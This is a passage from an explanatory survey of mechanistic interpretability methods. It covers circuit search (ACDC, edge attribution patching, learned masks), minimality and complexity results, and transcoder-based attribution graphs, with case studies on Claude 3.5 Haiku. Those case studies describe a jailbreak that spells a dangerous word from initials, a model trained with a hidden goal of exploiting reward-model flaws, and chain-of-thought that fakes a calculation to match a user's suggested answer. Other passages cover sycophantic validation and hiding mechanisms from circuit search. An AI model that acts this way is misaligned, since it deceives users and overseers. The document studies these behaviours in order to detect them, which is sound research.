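The effect is the size of the change in the model's output, weighted by the original token probabilities, so the method does not require the correct answer. With the name movers as $S$, CoAx ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding CoAx's eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced the gap between the circuit's and the model's responses to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads did not reduce it. In eight other models, heads chosen this way also completed circuits for repeated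 text better than random heads did.

The evidence for repair in general is weaker. The CoAx score agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. CoAx also depends on removing the right components. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, CoAx ranked the known backups no better than chance.

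Self-repair can make it hard to remove a misbehaviour by ablating its circuit, because a backup mechanism may restore the behaviour. Searching again after the ablation can reveal the backup if the test prompts still call for the behaviour. But the search may miss a mechanism that responds only to a secret trigger, since ablations on ordinary prompts may never activate it.

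## Searching for a small circuit

Faithfulness and completeness measure how good a proposed circuit is, but GPT-2 small has far too many sets of edges to test every one. Search procedures differ mainly in how they work out the effect of removing an edge. The slower ones rerun the model for each edge, while the faster ones estimate the effect from gradients or adjust all edges together.

### Patching one path at a time

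In its simplest form, path patching means patching a single edge. Wang and colleagues used it to find the IOI circuit, working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, keys or values, and so on.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single edges to whole paths. Take a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add their outputs to the input. Giving each path its own copy of the input turns the model into

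$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

When all four copies are the same, this is the ordinary model. To test whether the second layer uses the output of the first, the analyst sets $x_3$ to the corrupted input and leaves the other copies clean. Patching the first layer as a whole would also change $x_1$, which reaches the output without passing through the second layer.

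Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads, in which the key comes from a previous-token head and the query and value come straight from the tokens. In a two-layer attention-only model run on web text, these paths explained only 28% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Letting the queries, keys and values also pass through the other first-layer heads raised this to 49%. The explanation of the keys improved least, apparently because they also carry information from further back in the text.

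A patch gives the exact effect of a path on the chosen prompts and requires one run of the model per path and prompt pair. However, a person chooses which paths to test, and a plausible account can leave out most of the effect, as the induction result illustrates.

### Pruning backwards from the output

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed, makes these choices automatically:

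1. Start with the whole graph $G$ as the circuit $H$, and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge $e$ and replace what it carries with the corrupted value.
3. Remove the edge permanently if this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$:
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$
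4. Otherwise restore it. Continue with the next edge, and then with the next component.

On the task of giving a valid end year for a war, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders an edge after deciding on it. The threshold also limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With $\tau = 0.0001$, 30,000 removals could in principle add up to a divergence of 3, a very poor match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* states a stricter rule that compares the total divergence with $\tau$, so the total can't exceed the threshold.

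ACDC tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. With the logit difference as its metric, it never recovered IOI's negative name movers, because removing those heads raises the score. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Its results also depended on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one experiment, on the order in which it visited the edges.

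A search takes a lot of compute, mainly because it runs the model many times. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) applied ACDC to ten behaviours of GPT-2 small, and each search took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes. Searching a larger model takes more compute because the model has more edges and each pass takes longer.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

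$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(x),$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $x$. The loss here is the chosen metric with its sign reversed. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges. The analyst can then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, or build a circuit greedily from the scores, which Hanna and colleagues found gave more faithful circuits.

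The formula assumes that the effect is linear, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, so that its weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. If $s$ is 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from almost 1 to 0.5. But the curve is nearly flat at 10, with a slope of about 0.000045, so the formula estimates a change of −0.00045 instead of −0.5. EAP would therefore rank this edge as unimportant.

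Hanna and colleagues reduce the error by averaging the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts. With $x$ and $x'$ for the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score in their version, EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

They use $m = 5$, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. If $s$ moves in equal steps in the example, the five slopes average 0.025 and the estimate becomes −0.25, which is still only half the true change but large enough for the analyst to notice the edge. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, whereas EAP does not, because the unpatched model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

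In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied the same approximation for components instead of edges and found a second way it can miss important ones. A component may affect the output directly and, in the opposite direction, through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% brings the estimated total to about zero. To keep the two effects from cancelling in every pass, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. For queries and keys, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

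They also recommend using the estimates only to decide which components to patch first. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, too many to patch individually. Exact patches of the highest-ranked components rule out false positives. Patching random groups of the remaining components gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be, but only for the prompts tested.

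Even exact scores for single edges would not fully solve the problem, because they omit interactions between edges. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that if two small changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ enter the same component, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately $\Delta_1^\top Q\, \Delta_2$, where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the metric.

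These errors matter most when the circuit has to be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

### Learning a mask

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) adjusts all edges together. Each edge gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of the clean and corrupted signals. Gradient descent changes the masks, but not the model's weights, to keep the output close to the full model's and push as many masks as possible to 0. At the end, edges with masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 form the circuit.

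They compared the method with ACDC and EAP on IOI sentences from 30 templates, using circuits with about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. Lower KL divergence is better:

| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL | Time, 100,000 examples | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | – | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than guessing at this size. On IOI sentences from a single template, the three methods' results were much closer. ACDC's success on simple tasks is therefore weak evidence that it would work on varied ones.

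Edge Pruning also ran on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges. It found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluates true-or-false expressions such as "(not False) and True" with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit and the full model gave different answers on one expression in ten, which is more disagreement than the accuracies alone show.

Memory is the main constraint, because every component needs its own blend of all earlier outputs instead of one shared residual stream. The search on CodeLlama-13B used 32 high-end GPUs. The blending also makes the search approximate, since partly corrupted signals occur in neither the full model nor the final circuit. Even a circuit with 0.03% of the edges was too large for Bhaskar and colleagues to interpret fully.

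### Four meanings of "minimal"

All of these methods aim for a small circuit, but few guarantee one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality with a toy network of six nodes. It takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which leaves $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its nodes is $x_2$ for every input.

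| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

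The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is not subset-minimal, because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful alone. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal but twice as large as necessary. The five-node example is locally minimal too. The full network of six nodes is only quasi-minimal, because it stays faithful without $v_6$ but not without $v_1$.

Greedy pruning fails on this network. Starting from all six nodes, the search can remove only $v_6$. Removing $v_1$ makes the output always 0, removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ makes it $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and removing either $v_4$ or $v_5$ makes it $x_1$. So a search in any order stops at five nodes, although one node is enough. Repeated passes don't help, because reaching a smaller circuit requires removing two nodes at once.

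Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy pruning always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition, since $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. Real models can violate it too. Removing the backup and negative heads from the IOI circuit brings its logit difference closer to the full model's, so at some tolerances only the smaller circuit would be faithful.

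Even with monotonicity, the search may not find the smallest circuit. Suppose a model needs either component A alone or components B and C together. If the search tests A first, it removes A, because B and C are enough, and then can't remove B or C. It ends with two components instead of one.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal breaks the model. In this example, {A, B} and {A, C} are blocking sets. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. Under monotonicity, the smallest set of components that does so is the smallest circuit, here {A}. If only the small blocking sets are listed, the same method gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. In experiments on image classifiers, where they verified faithfulness over whole ranges of inputs, some circuits found by greedy search met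 this bound.

### Which searches are intractable

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard such searches are in multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of feed-forward layers. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the output is intractable even for a single input, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs makes the problem harder. Many of these problems remain hard even when the analyst accepts an approximate answer or when features such as the network's depth are small.

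A quasi-minimal circuit, by contrast, is easy to find. The analyst lists the components and removes them cumulatively. The full model is faithful and the empty circuit is not, so at some point a single removal breaks faithfulness, and a binary search finds such a point. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. Greedy pruning needs one test per edge, and repeating it until no single edge can be removed without breaking faithfulness can take on the order of $32{,}491^2$ tests, or about a billion. However, the binary search only guarantees that one edge in the circuit is necessary, and every other edge could be superfluous.

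Worst-case hardness is weak evidence about how hard the search is on a typical trained model. The proofs show only that every fast method fails on some networks, and training may rarely produce such networks. Selecting the smallest collection that covers all blocking sets is also hard in general, but Hadad and colleagues solved it for their networks with standard software. An analyst may also accept a circuit that is small but not the smallest. The results do rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network. This matters more for safety than for ordinary research, because someone who wanted to hide a mechanism could build a network on which the usual search fails.

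### Comparing the results

Without guarantees, researchers have to compare search methods by experiment. Mueller and colleagues used each method to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computed the circuit-model distance for each circuit (0 is a perfect match). In their model with a known IOI circuit, they also measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

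| Search method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions | Ranking of known edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |

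EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did badly on models other than GPT-2 small, partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, and perhaps also because it scores each edge in isolation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects both worked well in a later competition on the same benchmark.

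EAP-IG's good score here seems to conflict with its failure in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The tasks and models differ, and the benchmark's weighting of circuit sizes may also contribute. The distance is an area integrated over the fraction of edges kept, so circuits with at most 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range. A method can therefore score well mainly because its large circuits are faithful, even though an analyst who wants to read the circuit needs a small one.

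*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* instead uses statistical tests on individual circuits to check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The two circuits built into synthetic models met the ideal criteria, while the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, including the IOI circuit, met them only to varying degrees.

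Newer tools make searches easier to reuse and compare. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a program that prunes edges, then applied it to seven behaviours outside its training set. It found faithful circuits for most of them, but ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library of thirteen search algorithms. The developers have tested six of them on several model families. Two of those six need no corrupted prompts, which is useful when a misbehaviour has no obvious harmless counterpart.

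Some behaviours may have no small circuit. When the task was naming a country's capital, Khadka's ACDC searches didn't reach the target faithfulness of 0.9 at any of three thresholds. For induction, he had to keep about 16,000 of EAP-IG's highest-ranked edges, half of the graph, before they contained a faithful circuit. Poor rankings could explain part of this, but the behaviour may also be spread over many heads and MLPs.

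### Training models to have smaller circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then used a learned mask to find the circuit for each of several simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and the researchers could often explain individual neurons and connections.

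Forcing weights to zero makes a model less capable for its size. Larger sparse models recover some of that capability, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a modern assistant has. A circuit in a sparse model also explains only that model, not the ordinary dense model that a company deploys. The researchers tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translations between their activations, but the results were preliminary.

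## Circuits built from learned features

Neurons and attention heads in the dense models that companies deploy often perform several unrelated functions, so an edge between two of them shows that they interact, but not which functions are involved. Researchers can learn a new set of units, called features, for an existing model instead of training a new model with clearer parts. They then build the circuit from these features, each of which ideally represents one concept.

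### Superposition

Superposition is a likely reason why neurons have many functions. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. This works because only a few concepts are relevant at any one token.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, reading along its direction gives 1 and along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative values to zero removes this interference. If the first two concepts are present, their readings are both 0.5 and the third is −1, so the readings still distinguish the concepts that are present from the one that is absent, but the signal is weaker. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so no single label would describe it.

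A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to recover the separate directions. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

In a sparse feature circuit, the nodes are SAE features, and the analyst estimates their effects with gradients, much as edge attribution patching does for heads and MLPs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) mentions subject-verb agreement as one application. The ranking step is useful even without edges. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health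 information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts. For a feature with direction $d$, they estimated its contribution to an answer as

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big),$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts and $g$ the gradient of the model's loss on that answer. They then ranked features by the difference in $\delta$ between the two answers.

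Adding or subtracting the directions of the top 100 features confirmed that many of them influence misalignment. The highest-ranked feature, associated with provocative language, also ranked first in a second case, where a model inappropriately validated users' beliefs. Adding this feature to models without these problems increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%.

A ranking does not show how the features interact. SAE features describe what an activation contains, but the MLP that transforms it is still made of neurons. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons.

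### Building a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which are graphs of features that account for one output on one prompt. The Anthropic researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

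$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell} a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty that limits how many features are active.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised error of 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and a normalised error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the research model on prompts that it completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When they replaced all of its MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the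 cases.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore built a local replacement model, which corrects these errors:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and the denominators of its layer normalisation.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder and hold the saved values fixed.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. In the graph, this difference is an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

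The resulting model matches the original model's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

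$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t ,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^\ell$ the vector it writes at layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ the vector with which $t$ reads. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ adds up all paths between them through residual connections and attention heads. The value of $t$ before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. For transcoders trained on each layer separately, *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a simpler formula without attention, the activation of $s$ times the dot product of its writing vector and the reading vector of $t$. Only the activation depends on the prompt.

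Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. With $N$ for the resulting matrix, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most influential edges between them. This typically removes 90% of the nodes.

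Two scores measure how much of the computation passes through features. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens or features, with more influential nodes weighted more heavily. For a prompt that the research model completed with "telephone", the graph scored 0.61 for replacement, meaning that 39% of the influence came from error nodes, and 0.80 for completeness. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt.

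### A graph with three features

Consider the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". With invented weights, a small graph could look like this:

| Receiving node | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 from the token "Dallas" | 4 |
| "say a capital" | 2 from the token "capital" | 2 |
| "say Austin" | 2 from "Texas", 1 from "say a capital", 1 from an error node | 4 |
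| Logit of "Austin" | 3 from "say Austin", 1 from "Texas" | 4 |

The error node supplies a quarter of the input to "say Austin", which supplies three quarters of the input to the logit. The error node's influence on the logit is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, and the replacement score is 0.81. The completeness score is 0.93.

The "say a capital" feature has an influence of 0.19, the lowest of the three features, so pruning removes it first. If the removed feature counts as error, the replacement score falls to 0.63 and the completeness score to 0.84. The pruned graph runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Someone who saw only this graph might conclude that the model would answer "Austin" to any question about the state containing Dallas.

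If we restore the feature but enlarge the error node, so that "say Austin" receives 0.5 from each feature and 3 from the error node, the replacement score is 0.44 and completeness is 0.74. The graph still supports the claim that "Texas" contributes to the answer, but not that the model mainly reaches "Austin" by first identifying the state, because the error node could contain a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

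The two versions also predict different effects from switching off "Texas". The logit would fall from 4 to 1.5 with the small error node but only to about 2.6 with the large one. Both predictions hold the error node constant, but in the original model the missing computation might depend on the "Texas" feature, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

### Case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a path like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the active "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They applied the same method to three kinds of misbehaviour.

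The first was a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training. The model had to spell out a dangerous word from the initials of harmless ones and then give instructions related to it. In the graph, separate paths supplied the letters, but no feature represented the meaning of the whole word before the model wrote it. The model then began to comply and refused only after its first sentence. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesised that the model had not yet combined the dangerous word with the request for instructions. When they strongly activated a feature for that combination just after the model spelled the word, the model could refuse immediately.

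In the graph for the later refusal, features that mark a new sentence played an important role. Suppressing these features with attention patterns frozen mostly made the model refuse more directly. When attention patterns could change, the same intervention made the model continue to comply. The graph included relevant features but omitted how they affected the refusal.

The second case concerned chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. The model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it cannot compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested a final answer of 4. According to the graph, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 made the model less likely to give 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match. When the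 model instead had to compute the square root of 0.64, its reasoning was correct whatever the user suggested.

The third case was a model that Sam Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Its training data included fictional documents describing these flaws. One feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. According to the documents, reward models favoured poems that included a verse about the poem itself, and the model often added one to a poem it had just written. Suppressing the features related to the flaws reduced the probability that the model added such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

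However, the hidden goal did not fully explain the model's behavior. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate", another supposed preference of reward models. Paths that bypassed the flaw-related features contributed more to this answer, which suggests that training had also taught the model to give it more directly. Suppressing the flaw-related features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

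These cases show that an attribution graph can reveal a cause of misbehaviour that is not apparent from the output, but not how reliably it would reveal an unknown cause. The researchers knew about the hidden goal and had trained the transcoder on the documents that described it. They also chose the case studies from their successes, and report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that the method could easily miss a safety-relevant computation.

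Unusual prompts are particularly hard to trace. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Attackers often use unusual prompts because safety training may not cover them, and a transcoder's training data may not cover them either.

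Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default, including those that other features have suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a default "can't answer" response, so the model may make up an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. To add the suppressed feature to the graph, an analyst has to suspect it exists or find it by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names.

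### What the interventions test

In these experiments, the researchers changed features in the original model, usually by this procedure:

1. Change a feature's activation and calculate the resulting MLP outputs up to a chosen layer.
2. Hold those outputs fixed, usually along with the attention patterns.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and measure the effects on other features and the output.

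Up to the chosen layer, the direct effects agree with the graph by construction, so the informative results come from later layers, such as whether suppressing "Texas" weakens "say Austin" and then changes the answer. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so Ameisen and colleagues set them to a negative multiple of their usual value. They also typically selected the layer with the largest effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

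They also tested the 18-layer model more broadly. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The agreement declined over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more, so long chains of features are less reliable than single steps.

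### Does the replacement compute the answer the same way?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly while computing it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes absolute values as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a separate feature for it, although the original layer did not treat it separately. The extra feature reduced the number of active features. Olah removed it by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how small changes in each input affect each output. He describes the work as very preliminary, and does not expect a perfect Jacobian match to be desirable in real models because superposition affects the Jacobian too.

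Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps of a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output, but with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Transcoders trained separately on each layer kept the second step.

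The penalty on active features helps explain this result. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{16} = 4$, whereas 16 separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 16. The penalty is therefore smaller when one early feature writes to many layers, whether or not the original model computes the result early.

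The researchers found signs of the same problem in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, when it completed the text of a common software licence with "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation. The graph from separate transcoders contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, along with some memorisation. Suppressing the general features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence that the researchers had invented. This supports the second account, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out the first without knowing the model's true mechanism. A reader commenting on a post about the work argued that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy experiment did not test. A researcher replied that explaining how the model solves the task is a stronger requirement than predicting its output.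 A skipped step matters for safety under either view, because an analyst who relies on the graph would not know to monitor or intervene at that step.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk but defend cross-layer features because they make graphs easier to read. On one prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Combining repeated copies of a feature also reduces the chance that a single missing feature breaks the path. Their main safeguard is to test the graph on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that, by this standard, mechanisms count as equally faithful if they give the same output in every test, even if parts of the transcoder correspond to nothing in the original model.

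Tests on the original model can still distinguish better graphs from worse ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied attribution graphs to models that generate images. Intervening on features chosen from the graph corrected a colour bias more often, and destroyed the depicted object less often, than intervening on features chosen because they were active together. In one model, the graph-based intervention still destroyed a third of the objects.

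### Tracing attention

Freezing attention can remove the most important step from the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to answer this question. They split the residual stream at the attending token and at the attended token into SAE features. If these features have directions $f_i$ and $g_j$ and activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, the attention score is

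$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}.$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Each head's contribution to an edge was also calculated, so that an analyst knows which scores to examine.

In the example, the important heads attended to tokens with active features for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only where these heads compute their attention scores, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to get this result, probably because later heads compensated. In multiple-choice questions, the relevant heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features. The original graph had shown only that the model copied the letter of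 that option.

The extension has drawbacks. With 100 active features at each token, a single attention score has 10,000 feature pairs. A high score also does not fully explain the attention weight, which depends on the scores of all other tokens too. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues placed SAE features between all layers, so effects through MLPs were no longer linear. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of interactions by splitting a head's query-key space into a few interpretable subspaces. A score is high when query and key features align within one of these subspaces.

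### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes one output on one prompt, and the same behaviour may involve different features on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They group related features by hand to handle this variation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes to automate this grouping, which would make many graphs easier to compare.

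Transcoder features also have connections that do not depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues examined these for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most connections within this narrow set made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds into features for sums ending in 5. But across all text, two features that are never active together can have a large connection just because their directions overlap. Giving more weight to features that are often active together removes many of these irrelevant connections, but it also hides cases in which one feature consistently keeps another inactive, such as a feature that blocks a refusal.

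Graphs can also help compare models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs only from features that represent the difference between a base model and a version trained to reason. For safety analysis, this could narrow the search for problems to what changed during training, although a problem already in the base model would not appear as a feature.

### Splitting the weights instead

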